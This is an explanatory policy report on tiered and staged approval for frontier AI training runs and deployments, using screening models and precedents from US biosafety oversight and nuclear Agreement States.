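# Tiered licensing and staged approval of large AI training runs and deployments

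## What is tiered and staged approval?

Tiered and staged approval is a way of organising permission for risky work. In a tiered system, a local body decides routine applications, and a central authority decides those that are new, outside the usual scope or high-stakes. In a staged system, the applicant needs approval at several points in a project's life rather than once. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues note in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) that licensing of some kind is already common in air travel, power generation, drug manufacture and banking. Since 2023, researchers and legislators have proposed versions of it for the most capable AI models.

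Suppose two applicants seek approval. The first, an insurance company, wants to adapt an already approved AI model to draft letters about claims. It applies to its local body, here a private verifier accredited by the government. The verifier checks that the adaptation is small, that tests show no new dangerous abilities and that letter-writing falls within the uses originally approved, and it approves the application in two weeks. The second applicant, an AI developer, plans to train a new model with twenty times the computing power of its last one and expects the model to be good at designing biological experiments. The same verifier receives this application but may not decide it because, under a written rule, every project above a certain size must go to a national authority. The authority approves the training but requires the developer to seek approval again before its own staff use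 the model, and once more before the public does.

The written rule is an escalation trigger. A tier is a class of cases that share a decision-maker and a depth of review. A stage is a phase of the developer's project, and a gate is the approval the developer needs to enter the next stage. Triggers will miss some cases, so the central authority may also have a power of call-in, which lets it take over a case that no trigger has escalated. It might do this if it learned that the insurer's model had begun to give medical advice.

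Applicants may also get a re-examination, in which different reviewers look at the same application again, either because the rules require it or because the applicant asks. They can also appeal to a body that can annul or replace the decision. An approval system also needs a default rule for when a reviewer misses its deadline, and this rule can favour either side. Under the US drug law of 1938, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had only 60 days to refuse an unsafe drug, so delay favoured the manufacturer. Congress lengthened the period to 180 days in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for approving AI models.

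Tiers concern who decides, and stages concern when. The table places some invented cases on both dimensions.

| Who decides | Before training | Before staff use the model | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local body | Small adaptation of an approved model | Adapted model whose tests show nothing new | Update within the approved uses |
| Central authority | Training run far larger than any before it | Model with new abilities in biology | Model that anyone may download |

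A system can have tiers or stages without having both. *Certified Safe* describes a scheme in which a single regulator handles a gate before training, agreed experiments, and a second gate before deployment. China's rules divide the work by tier. Generative AI services complete a national filing, while local regulators register applications that only call a filed model, as MLex reports in *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

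### From training run to release

The model behind a chatbot is a very long list of numbers called weights. A training run is the computation that sets them. The developer's computers feed the model a stretch of text, have it predict the next token (a word or part of a word), measure the error, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce it. They repeat this over trillions of tokens, and later phases reward the model for useful answers or finished tasks. A large run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that companies do a great deal of planning and checking before they start one, which a regulator can examine before any training has happened.

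The usual measure of a run's size is its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into it. The abbreviation is FLOP, for floating-point operations. One way to count starts from the model. Passing a token through the model takes about two operations for each weight, a multiplication and an addition, and working out the corrections takes about four more. So, roughly:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

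Training a model with 500 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens of text comes to 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³), or 6 × 10²⁵ operations. If a design uses only some of its weights for each token, only those weights count. The other way to count operations is to multiply the number of chips by the speed each one achieves in practice and by the running time. Twenty thousand chips that each manage 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish the same run in about 87 days. An inspector who has both figures can check one against the other.

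Compute is a proxy for capability, which is what regulators care about. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time, and *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) defines frontier AI in much the same way. The earlier paper by Anderljung and colleagues limits the term to models that could pose severe risks to public safety. They suggested 10²⁶ operations as a first filter because it was probably above every training run up to 2023. They expected the filter to need refining, since better data and algorithms can produce a leading model with less compute.

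Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, more specific body of data, as in the insurer's project. It can change a model's behaviour with so little compute that a threshold set for large training runs would not apply. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford spent under $600 fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA model to imitate ChatGPT, although the copy fell short of the original.

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, or of how well its developer can control it. A good evaluation can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but showing that it lacks one is much harder, because nobody can try every task and users keep finding methods that the testers did not. Anderljung and colleagues give the example of asking a model to reason step by step, which markedly improved its answers. An approval based on evaluations therefore depends on what people knew how to test for at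 the time, which is a reason to review it later.

A developer can widen access to a trained model in stages. In internal deployment, the developer uses the model within the company, for example to write its own software. In a limited release, chosen outsiders such as testers or selected customers get access. A public release opens the model to everyone, usually through a chatbot or an API, which lets other companies' programs send requests to the model. In all these cases the weights can stay on computers that the developer controls. Releasing the weights gives up that control, since anyone can then copy the model, run it privately and fine-tune it.

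Unlike the other steps, that last step cannot be undone. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recommends hosted or contractual access for the most capable systems because it lets the provider identify users, log what they do and cut them off. A restricted release of weights can quickly become a public one. In February 2023, Meta gave LLaMA's weights only to researchers who applied for them, and within a week people had posted the weights on several websites, in breach of the terms.

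Outsiders may not know when a company deploys a model internally. The company can use the model for months before releasing it, or never release it and sell only what it produces. Thieves can also steal the weights during that time. A system that requires approval only for public release would miss both the internal use and any theft before release.

### Notification, registration, filing, licence, prohibition

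Those are the main instruments a government can use, in rough order of strictness. *Council Directive 2013/59/Euratom* (2013), a European law on radiation, contains most of them. Anyone planning work with radiation must notify the authority beforehand, unless their country has exempted the source as too weak to matter (the cathode-ray tube in an old television can qualify). Where the law requires only notification, they do not need permission. The next instrument is registration, which EUR-Lex's consolidated text of the directive (2014) defines as permission granted through a simplified procedure, on conditions that apply to a whole class of work. A licence is a document that permits a particular practice and sets conditions for it. A hospital's X-ray machine needs either registration or a licence. Running a nuclear facility or giving patients radioactive substances always requires a licence.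 The directive also forbids some conduct outright, such as deliberately diluting radioactive material to bring it below the level at which controls end.

How strict the control should be depends on the size and likelihood of the exposure and on how much the control would reduce that exposure. The second consideration is easier to forget, but it means that a demanding licence fails the directive's test if it doesn't reduce the danger, however grave the danger is.

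Filing is hard to classify, but this report places it between registration and licence. The word suggests a kind of notification, in which an office receives documents and stores them. In China, however, filing typically takes two to five months, according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape*, and a wait that long looks more like a review. How strict filing is depends on whether officials can delay a service while they read the documents.

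Names are unreliable elsewhere too. The US *Administrative Procedure Act*, for example, counts registrations, certificates, charters and even statutory exemptions as forms of "license". A better test is to call a permission a licence if the activity is unlawful until the authority agrees to it. Approval regulation is a form of licensing in which a company may not sell a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator has accepted evidence of its safety.

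A country can also tighten its requirements over time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* outlines a path in which companies would first notify the government of planned large training runs, later submit a structured argument that a run is acceptably safe, and eventually wait for approval of particular runs, as companies already do for rocket launches. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* goes further and proposes a capability ceiling above which nobody should build or deploy a system.

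### What a licence attaches to

An AI licence could apply to at least five things: the company, the model, the training run, the data centre or the use.

Supervisors in the European Union license banks as companies and can revoke those licences. An authority could license an AI developer in the same way, after examining its security, staff and procedures for handling risk. Revocation would be a powerful threat, but the licence would be little guide to whether the company's next model is dangerous. A licence for the model itself is closer to the type certificate that the US Federal Aviation Administration issues for an aircraft design. It suits decisions about release, and it can be split further. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) treats API access and release of the weights as separate things to control, alongside training.

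An authority that licenses a training run has to judge a model that does not exist yet. It must rely on forecasts of the model's abilities and the developer's plans for testing and security, which are weaker evidence than it would have after training. But this licence can require protection against theft from the first day of training. A data-centre licence would resemble a nuclear facility licence, and large data centres are hard to hide. However, one data centre may serve hundreds of customers, nearly all of them doing something harmless, and its operator may not know which of them is training what.

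Licensing the use works best where the harm depends on the setting, as with facial recognition by the police. It works less well for general-purpose models. Anderljung and colleagues argue that rules for a few safety-critical sectors would not cover the people most likely to misuse a frontier model, since criminals and hostile governments do not apply to a sector regulator. These approaches can be combined, as in the invented cases above, where the insurer relies on a licence for the model and needs approval for a use, while the developer needs approval for a training run.

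### The licensing debate of 2023

The proposal to license AI models gained prominence in the US Congress in the spring of 2023. On 19 April Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, told a subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee that "we need a licensing regime" covering the models, the computing power behind them and openly released trained models. He worried mainly that others would steal American models and use them to make cyber and biological weapons. On 16 May Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, asked the Senate Judiciary Committee for a new agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and to withdraw licences where necessary, as Understanding AI reported in *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*. In July Anderljung and colleagues argued at length that licensing suits only the highest-risk activities, where evidence points to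 possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate. They added that applying it to the models of the time could impose an excessive burden. The framework that Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published in September went further. The text from Senator Blumenthal's office names GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, as an example of a model that would bring a company under the regime. An independent oversight body would run the regime, and licences would depend on risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting.

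Altman later took the other side. In May 2025 he told senators that requiring developers to vet their systems before release would be "disastrous" for the industry (Lima-Strong, *Transcript*, 2025). In June 2026 he urged Congress to fund government testing without requiring approval (The Next Web, *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*). By then OpenAI was close to going through something like a review itself. Altman said the company made "many changes" during weeks of talks with US officials before the general release of its GPT-5.6 models (Fortune, *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials*, 2026). Officials also reviewed its Astra model before release, which Altman described as a voluntary process (Axios, *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026).

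## Why should some cases be decided locally and others centrally?

A reviewer can make two errors: approving a dangerous project and refusing a safe one. If a second reviewer is added and both must approve, fewer dangerous projects get through, but so do fewer safe ones. If either approval is enough, more of both get through. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, built a simple model of this trade-off to compare centralised economies with market ones, but it fits a regulator with two levels just as well. They called the arrangement that needs both approvals a hierarchy and the one that needs only one a polyarchy.

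Suppose each reviewer approves a certain kind of project with probability p, and the two judge independently. The probability that the project goes ahead is then:

both must approve: p²

either is enough: 1 − (1 − p)²

Suppose each of two reviewers approves 90% of safe projects and 20% of dangerous ones. Requiring both approvals lets through 81% of the safe projects and 4% of the dangerous ones. Requiring only one approval lets through 99% of the safe projects and 36% of the dangerous ones.

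The two rules give different results only when the reviewers disagree, so the choice between them depends on what the disputed projects are worth. Sah and Stiglitz (1985) made this point in the discussion paper that preceded their article. If 5 of 100 applications are dangerous, the reviewers will disagree on an average of 17.1 safe projects and 1.6 dangerous ones. Refusing the disputed projects is right if a dangerous project does more than about eleven times as much harm as a safe one does good. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon easily exceeds that threshold, while software that drafts letters about insurance claims probably doesn't.

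### What a trigger saves

Here the local body is the first reviewer and the central authority is the second. The table shows what happens to the same 100 applications under four arrangements. In the last two, the central authority reviews only locally approved cases that a trigger flags.

| Arrangement | Safe projects approved | Dangerous projects approved | Central reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local review alone | 85.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
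| Central review of everything approved locally | 76.95 | 0.2 | 86.5 |
| Trigger that flags 80% of dangerous and 10% of safe cases | 84.6 | 0.36 | 9.4 |
| Trigger that flags 20% of dangerous and 10% of safe cases | 84.6 | 0.84 | 8.8 |

Reviewing every case centrally prevents four-fifths of the dangerous approvals, but it also blocks more than eight safe projects and takes 86.5 reviews. The good trigger achieves 80% of that reduction in dangerous approvals with about a ninth of the reviews, and it blocks less than one safe project.

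The bad trigger misses four out of five dangerous cases, and the central authority might not notice. Most flagged cases are safe under either trigger, so the authority's workload is almost the same with both, and counting the cases it receives would not reveal the problem.

These figures depend on flagged cases getting two reviews. Some systems instead send flagged applications straight to the central authority. If that authority is only as accurate as the local body, this arrangement approves 85.5 safe projects and 1 dangerous one, the same as local review alone. To match the good trigger's 0.36 dangerous approvals without a local review, the central authority would have to approve only 4% of the dangerous projects it reviews, instead of 20%.

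### Reviewers who make the same mistakes

The p² formula assumes that the central reviewer's errors are independent of the local reviewer's. That is unlikely if both rely on the same test results from the company. In the extreme case, the central authority approves every dangerous project that the local body approved, so the second review adds no protection.

Li and Hai (2026) measured this problem in AI reviewers, which licensing bodies might use to cope with their workload. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, they had 28 language models accept or reject factual claims, solutions to mathematical problems, computer programs and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. The correct answers were known. They then estimated how strongly the judgments behind the votes were correlated, on a scale where 0 means independent and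 1 means identical. When they asked the same model repeatedly, the median correlation was 1.00, so asking again added almost nothing. Openly available models from different families still had an average correlation of about 0.6 on the items they should have rejected.

If the worked example uses that 0.6 and the same statistical model, two reviewers who each approve 20% of dangerous projects would both approve about 10% of them, instead of 4%. Central review of everything would then let through 0.5 dangerous projects instead of 0.2, and the good trigger would let through 0.6 instead of 0.36. The second review still helps, but much less than the simple formula implies.

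Local and central reviewers may make the same mistakes even if their models come from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Overlapping training data is one likely reason, although some of the answers may also have leaked into that data. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that models can also agree because some questions are hard for everyone. For a licensing system, the cause matters mainly because it determines the remedy. If the reviewers share habits or information, the central authority should use different reviewers and run its own tests. If the cases are just hard, it needs better tests, and until it has them it will tend to miss the same dangerous projects as the local body.

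Disagreement can also determine which cases are escalated. In *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), Berger, Analytis and colleagues had a person and an AI system judge each case separately, and a second person decided only if they disagreed. They tested this on existing data from skin cancer diagnosis, deepfake detection, geopolitical forecasting and predictions of criminal rearrest. It needed 28% to 44% fewer human decisions than a majority vote of three people and was up to 10 percentage points more accurate.

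Suppose that, for the 100 applications, the local reviewer and an AI check are equally accurate and independent, and the central authority settles their disagreements. This approves 92.3 safe projects and 0.52 dangerous ones, with 18.7 central reviews. It approves more safe projects than the good trigger but also more dangerous ones, because a dangerous project that both the reviewer and the AI check wrongly approve never reaches the central authority. Berger and colleagues point out that a designer can choose which kind of error a machine is more likely to make. To approve fewer dangerous projects, a licensing body could use an AI check that rejects projects more readily, though this would require more central reviews.

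### Applicants and local bodies adapt

When the trigger for escalation is written down, applicants can see what to avoid. If a rule escalates every project above a certain size, a developer can split one project into two or stay just below the limit. If it escalates new models but not adaptations, a developer can describe a new model as an adaptation. Applicants with something to hide have the most reason to do this, so a trigger that catches 80% of dangerous cases in its first year may catch far fewer once applicants have studied it. In the table, a drop in the share caught from 80% to 20% more than doubles the number of dangerous approvals.

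The call-in power helps if somebody notices the evasion. The central authority could also review a random sample of unflagged cases, which applicants can't avoid by drafting carefully. But sampling finds rare failures slowly. With the good trigger, checking a tenth of the unflagged approvals would turn up a dangerous project about once in 5,000 applications, even if the checker recognised every dangerous project in the sample. Frontier AI developers will submit far fewer applications than that, so the authority would have to look for the trigger's weak points directly, for example by asking experts to design a dangerous project that escapes it.

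Local reviewers adapt too. In a more elaborate version of the model, Sah and Stiglitz let reviewers choose how strict to be, and found that reviewers in a hierarchy should be more lenient than those in a polyarchy, because each knows that another reviewer also checks the project. This makes sense when the centre reviews everything the local body approves, but under a trigger the centre reviews only a small share. Suppose the local body relaxes anyway and approves 40% of dangerous projects instead of 20%. Even with the good trigger, 0.72 dangerous projects get through, twice as many as before. A local body may also be lenient for worse reasons, such as depending on the applicant for income.

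### Why exceptions go up

In the screening model, reviewers are interchangeable, but a central authority can know things that local bodies don't. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, explains why organisations divide knowledge this way. Solving problems takes knowledge, and it takes time and effort to learn it or to find someone who has it. It is therefore efficient for front-line workers to learn to solve the common, easy problems and pass the rest to specialists, who learn the rarer and harder ones.

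If fifty local bodies each received one application a year involving advanced biology, and each hired its own biologist, those biologists would spend most of the year on other work and none would see enough cases to compare them. One central team could review all fifty. If that team also had to review routine applications, such as those for letter-writing software, its biologists would have less time for the cases that need their expertise.

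There is some evidence that such hierarchies are productive. Garicano and Hubbard estimated in *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, using data on the earnings and organisation of US lawyers, that these hierarchies raise the profession's output by at least 30%. But this is little evidence about safety, because a hierarchy could help lawyers handle more cases without helping regulators avoid dangerous approvals.

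The analogy with licensing is also weak because Garicano's workers know when a problem is beyond them and ask for help, while a local reviewer may approve a dangerous model because nothing about it looks unusual. A written trigger partly makes up for this by sending the case to the central body even if the reviewer has no doubts. The local body should still be free to refer other cases, because its staff may notice something the rule's drafters did not foresee.

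The division of work between local and central reviewers should change as knowledge spreads. A capability that is new this year may be common in two years, with standard tests that any competent verifier can run. Scarce specialists are then no longer needed to run the tests, and the trigger should stop sending those cases to the central body unless the possible harm still justifies it.

### Local knowledge and distant harm

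Local bodies also have advantages. In *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism* (2002), the economist Wallace Oates gives two reasons why central governments serve differing local needs badly. They don't know enough about what each place wants or what things cost there, and even when they do, political pressure for equal treatment makes it hard to act on that knowledge. His general guideline is to give a task to the lowest level of government whose territory contains both its benefits and its costs.

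Oates (2001), in *A Reconsideration of Environmental Federalism*, distinguishes three situations that show how the guideline applies to pollution. The quality of drinking water depends almost entirely on what happens locally, so a local government can weigh the costs and benefits itself. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from, so no local government controls the damage its residents suffer, and a higher level must set the standard. Most pollution falls in between, like acid rain, which crosses some borders but not others. Central intervention can help there, but Oates stresses that a single national standard will usually be wrong, because the damage depends on where the pollution starts and where it lands.

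An insurer's letter-writing model is mostly like drinking water, because its bad answers harm the insurer's own customers. A reviewer who knows the insurance business is well placed to judge it. A model that could help design a pathogen is more like carbon dioxide, because the people at risk could live anywhere. Suppose a province contains 2% of those people but would get all of the project's benefits, and its agency cares only about its own residents. In the screening example, a second approval was worthwhile once the harm exceeded about eleven times the benefit. For this agency, the threshold would be more than 500 times the benefit. Even an honest, expert and careful agency could therefore approve projects that the country as a whole should refuse. A private verifier faces a similar problem if the people at risk are not its customers.

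Economists call such effects on outsiders spillovers. Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart (2024), in *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century*, review the research on them. In a model by Besley and Coate, local decisions are better when spillovers are weak, because they fit local preferences, and central decisions are better when spillovers are strong. In some models, however, local governments pay one another or compete in ways that happen to correct the problem. *Revisiting the “Decentralization Theorem”* (2007) shows that stronger spillovers can narrow the advantage of centralisation when local governments would spend more than the central one, because each area then benefits from its neighbours' higher spending. The same could happen in licensing if some local bodies were stricter than the central one, because their caution would also protect people elsewhere.

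Local bodies may also lower their standards to attract business, in a "race to the bottom". Oates thought this danger was overstated. After the Reagan administration gave US states some environmental responsibilities in the 1980s, a handful of studies looked for such a race and found no drop in spending on pollution control or in environmental quality. This is only mildly reassuring for AI. Residents breathe the smoke from a local factory and can punish the officials who allowed it, but they have much less reason to do so when a risk falls mainly on other people. A company can also rent computers in another state more easily than it can move a factory.

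Local decisions also allow experiments. Oates, in *Environmental Federalism*, doubts that the United States would have adopted its successful national market in sulphur emissions in 1990 without earlier trials by state and local governments. If one office holds all the power, a lot also depends on who runs it. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, found that the quality of managers varies more over time in centralised systems, where one good or bad decision-maker has a large effect on later appointments. Both points favour leaving as much as possible to local bodies, provided that mistakes stay small enough to correct.

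### When to send a case up

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended their model to ask how many reviewers an organisation should have, weighing the benefit of more evaluation against its cost. The same reasoning gives a rule for a single case that the local body is ready to approve. The central authority should review it if the expected loss avoided is greater than the cost of the review, the delay and any mistaken refusal:

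q × r × L > C + D + (1 − q) × f × B

On the left, q is the probability that the project is dangerous, given what the local body knows, r is the probability that the central authority would stop a dangerous project, and L is the loss if nobody does. On the right, C is the cost of the review and D is the cost of the delay. The last term covers the chance that the project is safe but the central authority refuses it, where f is the probability that it refuses a safe project and B is the benefit lost.

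Suppose that in the example a safe project is worth $10 million, and that review and delay together cost $500,000. The good trigger separates the locally approved projects into flagged ones, with an 8.6% chance of being dangerous, and unflagged ones, with a chance of about 0.26%. The central authority stops 80% of dangerous projects and refuses 10% of safe ones. The rule then gives these results:

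| Loss from one dangerous project | What should go to the central authority |
|---|---|
| Below about $21 million | Nothing |
| From about $21 million to $720 million | Flagged cases only |
| Above about $720 million | Everything the local body approves |

So a trigger is worth having only when the potential losses are moderate. When they are small, a second review isn't worth the effort, even for suspicious cases. When they are very large, the harm from the few dangerous projects that the trigger misses outweighs the effort saved by reviewing fewer cases, so the centre should review every project.

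Even double review approves 0.2 dangerous applications in every 100. If each dangerous approval causes a loss of more than about $3.6 billion, these losses exceed the value of all the safe approvals, and it would be better to refuse all 100 applications. To avoid refusing them all, an authority needs more accurate tests, further independent reviews, or a way to reduce the possible loss. For an AI model, it might reduce the loss by approving a limited release that it can stop and withholding permission to publish the weights.

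Nobody can supply exact values for a new kind of AI model, and a local body that estimated them case by case might choose figures that suit the applicant. Written triggers reduce this discretion by relying on features that people can check. Novelty is a reasonable trigger because it makes q uncertain and because what the centre learns from one new case will help with the next. The number of people at risk is another, because it affects L. Li and Hai's results suggest focusing on the size of the losses first. When they chose how many of a group of AI reviewers had to approve, accounting for the losses from the two kinds of error produced about four-fifths of the improvement over a simple majority vote, and modelling the correlation between reviewers produced the rest.

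High stakes don't justify a control that does little to reduce the danger, as is also the case under the European radiation rules. If the central authority lacks the staff or access to detect the danger, central review will do little to reduce it, and the money would do more good if spent on better tests. Delay can also be dangerous. If a developer needs central permission to repair a security flaw in a model that people already use, the flaw stays open while the application waits. The local body should approve such repairs at once and report them to the central authority afterwards.

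## How do other fields divide approvals between local bodies and a central authority?

Regulators usually use lists and thresholds to set which applications the central authority decides, rather than estimating the expected losses for each one. They revise these lists and thresholds as they learn more or as politics changes. US regulators have done this for biosafety and nuclear materials, and European regulators have done it for medicines and banks.

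### Biosafety: a committee in each institution

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds much of the country's biomedical research and attaches safety rules to the money. Its guidelines on genetic engineering, first issued in 1976, cover work with recombinant DNA (made by joining genetic material from different sources) and synthetic genetic material. An institution that takes NIH money for such work must apply the guidelines to all such work it does, whoever funds it. A company with no NIH funding need not follow them, so they are a funding condition rather than a licence.

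The local body is an institutional biosafety committee. Section III of NIH's guidelines, in the April 2024 version, sorts experiments into six categories:

| Section | Work covered | Approval needed before work starts |
|---|---|---|
| III-A | Giving a microbe a drug resistance it is not known to acquire naturally, if this could make disease harder to control | NIH Director and local committee |
| III-B | Cloning genes for extremely potent toxins; repeating the kind of experiment the Director has already approved | NIH's Office of Science Policy and local committee |
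| III-C | Putting engineered genetic material into people | Local committee, plus any other regulator with authority, such as the FDA |
| III-D | Most work with disease-causing agents, whole animals or large cultures | Local committee |
| III-E | Low-risk work that fits no other category | None; the researcher notifies the committee on starting, and it reviews the work afterwards |
| III-F | Exempt work, such as copying a bacterium's own DNA inside that bacterium | None |

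The toxin rule is easy to apply because it sets a numerical threshold. It covers toxins that kill half the animals tested at a dose below 100 nanograms per kilogram of body weight, or about seven millionths of a gram for an animal as heavy as a person. The drug-resistance rule takes more judgement because someone has to decide whether the new trait could make a disease harder to control. A committee that isn't sure can ask the Office of Science Policy for a ruling. It can also consult the office about an experiment that falls outside the rule but still raises public health concerns.

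Cases can also move to a lower level of review. Once the Director has approved a drug-resistance experiment, the Office of Science Policy can clear a later one as equivalent if the two do not differ in substance and no new safety information has emerged.

Laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels. A committee can add precautions on its own, but it usually needs NIH's agreement to go below the level in the guidelines. One exception is for influenza viruses that carry a minority of their genes from dangerous H5N1 bird flu. A committee may move this work from an enhanced level 3 to level 2 if certain conditions hold, and it should look for evidence from at least two animal models that the new virus multiplies less and causes milder disease.

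NIH monitors institutions mainly through reports. Institutions register their committees, update the details every year and report serious accidents and violations within 30 days, or immediately for some exposures. If an institution breaks the rules, NIH can cut its funding or require advance NIH approval for any or all of its genetic engineering projects. Even a routine project can then need central approval, because NIH no longer trusts the local reviewer.

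### The end of national case-by-case review

NIH created a national panel, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, in 1974. When the first gene therapy trials began around 1990, the panel debated each proposal in public before the NIH Director decided whether to approve it. The panel's role then shrank in steps. Under the NIH (1998) guidelines, a trial needed approval from the local biosafety committee and an ethics board but only had to register with NIH. The national panel picked out unusual trials for discussion. From 2016 the panel generally took up a trial only if a local body asked it to and the trial was new in some important way, such as the first use of a delivery method in people.

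NIH ended the reviews in April 2019, mainly because of duplication (NIH, 2019). Gene therapy researchers had to send protocols, annual reports and reports of serious side effects to both NIH and the FDA, a requirement that researchers in other clinical fields did not face. The local committees kept their role and the FDA kept its legal authority over the trials, so each trial still had a local and a central reviewer.

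Several of the 43 public comments opposed parts of the change. Some argued that local committees lacked the expertise to review clinical trials and relied on the national panel's discussions. Others wanted local committees to be able to request national review, especially of trials in children. NIH replied that there was too little evidence to justify special oversight for gene therapy, and that doubting whether local committees could manage alone undermined their authority. In making the point about authority, NIH assumed that the committees were competent, which the critics disputed.

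One commenter observed that few trials had gone to public review since 2016 and suggested that the panel's members would have chosen more if they could. We can't tell from the low number whether that is true, because when local bodies decide which cases to escalate, few referrals may mean that the cases are easy or that nobody recognises the hard ones.

NIH now proposes to replace the guidelines. The draft in its *Request for Comment* (2026) would extend the rules beyond genetic engineering to most laboratory research with agents that can harm people. NIH and the local committee would both have to approve work with new, emerging or animal-borne agents that have no standard containment level. The full local committee would decide most other work with dangerous or genetically modified agents. A single member or small group could approve lower-risk work, such as research with well-understood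 cell lines, or pass it to the full committee.

The draft would also move some containment decisions to local committees, according to a table of changes from NIH (2026). NIH sorts disease-causing agents into four risk groups by how serious the disease is and whether treatments exist. Local committees could lower containment for group 2 agents without asking NIH. For the more dangerous groups 3 and 4, NIH would decide the initial request to lower containment, and local committees could then approve work at the level NIH had accepted. NIH would publish these decisions, so a committee at one university could use a precedent from another.

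In return, each institution would need NIH to approve a written assurance of compliance, valid for up to four years, and would have to post its incident reports online. The comment period ended on 19 October 2026. NIH (2026) plans to publish the final policy in the fall of 2026, and the new rules would apply six months after publication.

Central control over the most dangerous research has grown. On 28 July 2026 the White House issued a policy restricting certain research abroad and "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which can make pathogens more harmful. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that the policy replaces oversight based on a limited list of pathogens with a test of the research's potential consequences. The new test is harder to evade by choosing an unlisted pathogen, but also harder to apply. According to NIH's *Biosafety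 and Biosecurity Policy*, work identified as potentially dangerous gain-of-function research remains on hold until NIH has its own rules for carrying out the policy.

### Nuclear materials: a state takes over a whole class

In most US states, a hospital that treats cancer with radioactive iodine applies to the state for its nuclear licence, while a company that runs a reactor applies to the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). A 1959 law lets the federal regulator give up its authority over certain materials to a state whose governor signs an agreement with it. Kentucky became the first of these Agreement States in 1962 (National Law Review, *Tennessee Establishes First-in-the-Nation State Regulatory Framework for Fusion Machines*). Indiana became the 41st on 30 September 2026 and took over 213 licences (Hale, *Indiana Gains Oversight of Radioactive Materials*, 2026). Even before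 Indiana joined, Agreement States had jurisdiction over 14,916 of the country's 16,740 radioactive materials licences, or 89% (NRC, *Results of the Annual Count of Active Radioactive Material Licenses*, 2026).

The NRC and the states divide authority by type of material and facility. Under the draft agreement in NRC's *State of Indiana* (2026), the state would regulate most radioactive materials used in medicine, industry and universities, as well as uranium, thorium and small quantities of fissile material. The NRC would keep authority over reactors, uranium enrichment plants, imports, exports and disposal at sea. It would also keep some work that the state could later ask to take over, such as safety evaluations of sealed radioactive sources. Wyoming gained authority in a similar way in April 2026, when the NRC let it regulate certain radioactive material recovered during mineral processing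 (NRC, 2026).

For fissile material, the limit on state control is a quantity too small to sustain a chain reaction. The NRC's regulations express it as a sum:

grams of uranium-235 ÷ 350 + grams of uranium-233 ÷ 200 + grams of plutonium ÷ 200 ≤ 1

A laboratory with 175 grams of uranium-235 and 100 grams of plutonium is exactly at the limit. Since the rule counts the materials together, a laboratory can't stay under state control by holding slightly less than the maximum of each.

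The NRC handles applications above that limit from the start. Below it, states have no routine process for referring difficult applications to the NRC, and the agreement gives the NRC no ordinary power to take one over. To regain the authority it gave up over these materials, the NRC must suspend or end all or part of the agreement. It normally has to give the state notice and a chance for a hearing first, but in an emergency it can suspend the agreement temporarily without either if the state has failed to deal with the danger.

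The NRC therefore checks the state programme more than the individual licence. Before Indiana's agreement, NRC staff assessed the state's laws, procedures and staff (four full-time posts) against 28 criteria. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Agreement States* describes the audits that follow an agreement, on average every four years. A team from the NRC and other states reviews staffing, training, inspections, licensing decisions and responses to incidents. The NRC's own materials programme undergoes the same audit, and state regulators were due to help lead one in June 2026.

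A senior board then decides what to do about the findings. A state regulator sits on every such board, according to the Organization of Agreement States, though the chair has the final say. For weak programmes, NRC rules allow monitoring and heightened oversight, and the NRC's commissioners can put a state on probation. The Organization of Agreement States' *Mississippi Agreement State / NMP IMPEP Process* shows that in Mississippi the director, the head of the materials team and two inspectors left in November 2021. Auditors recommended probation in 2022, and NRC (2022) announced it that October, eleven months after the departures.

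The NRC has since allowed longer gaps between audits for programmes that perform well, according to its *Agreement State Communications for 2026* (2026). This saves work where staff are stable, but an earlier good audit would not reveal a sudden loss of staff like Mississippi's. State regulators told the commissioners in June 2026 that many programmes lacked staff, training and experts, according to the transcript in NRC's *Meeting with the Organization of Agreement States* (2026). Some employees of one state were handling licences for another state as contractors in their spare time.

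Fusion is an exception to the idea that specialists sit at the centre. At the same meeting, state representatives described the states as the country's experts on experimental fusion machines, which states have regulated for decades. On 9 June 2026, Tennessee brought in the first state rules written specifically for fusion, while the NRC was still working on its federal rule. National Law Review explains that when the NRC makes a new rule that states must adopt, they have three years to issue compatible regulations. States must copy the federal wording of some rules but have more freedom with others.

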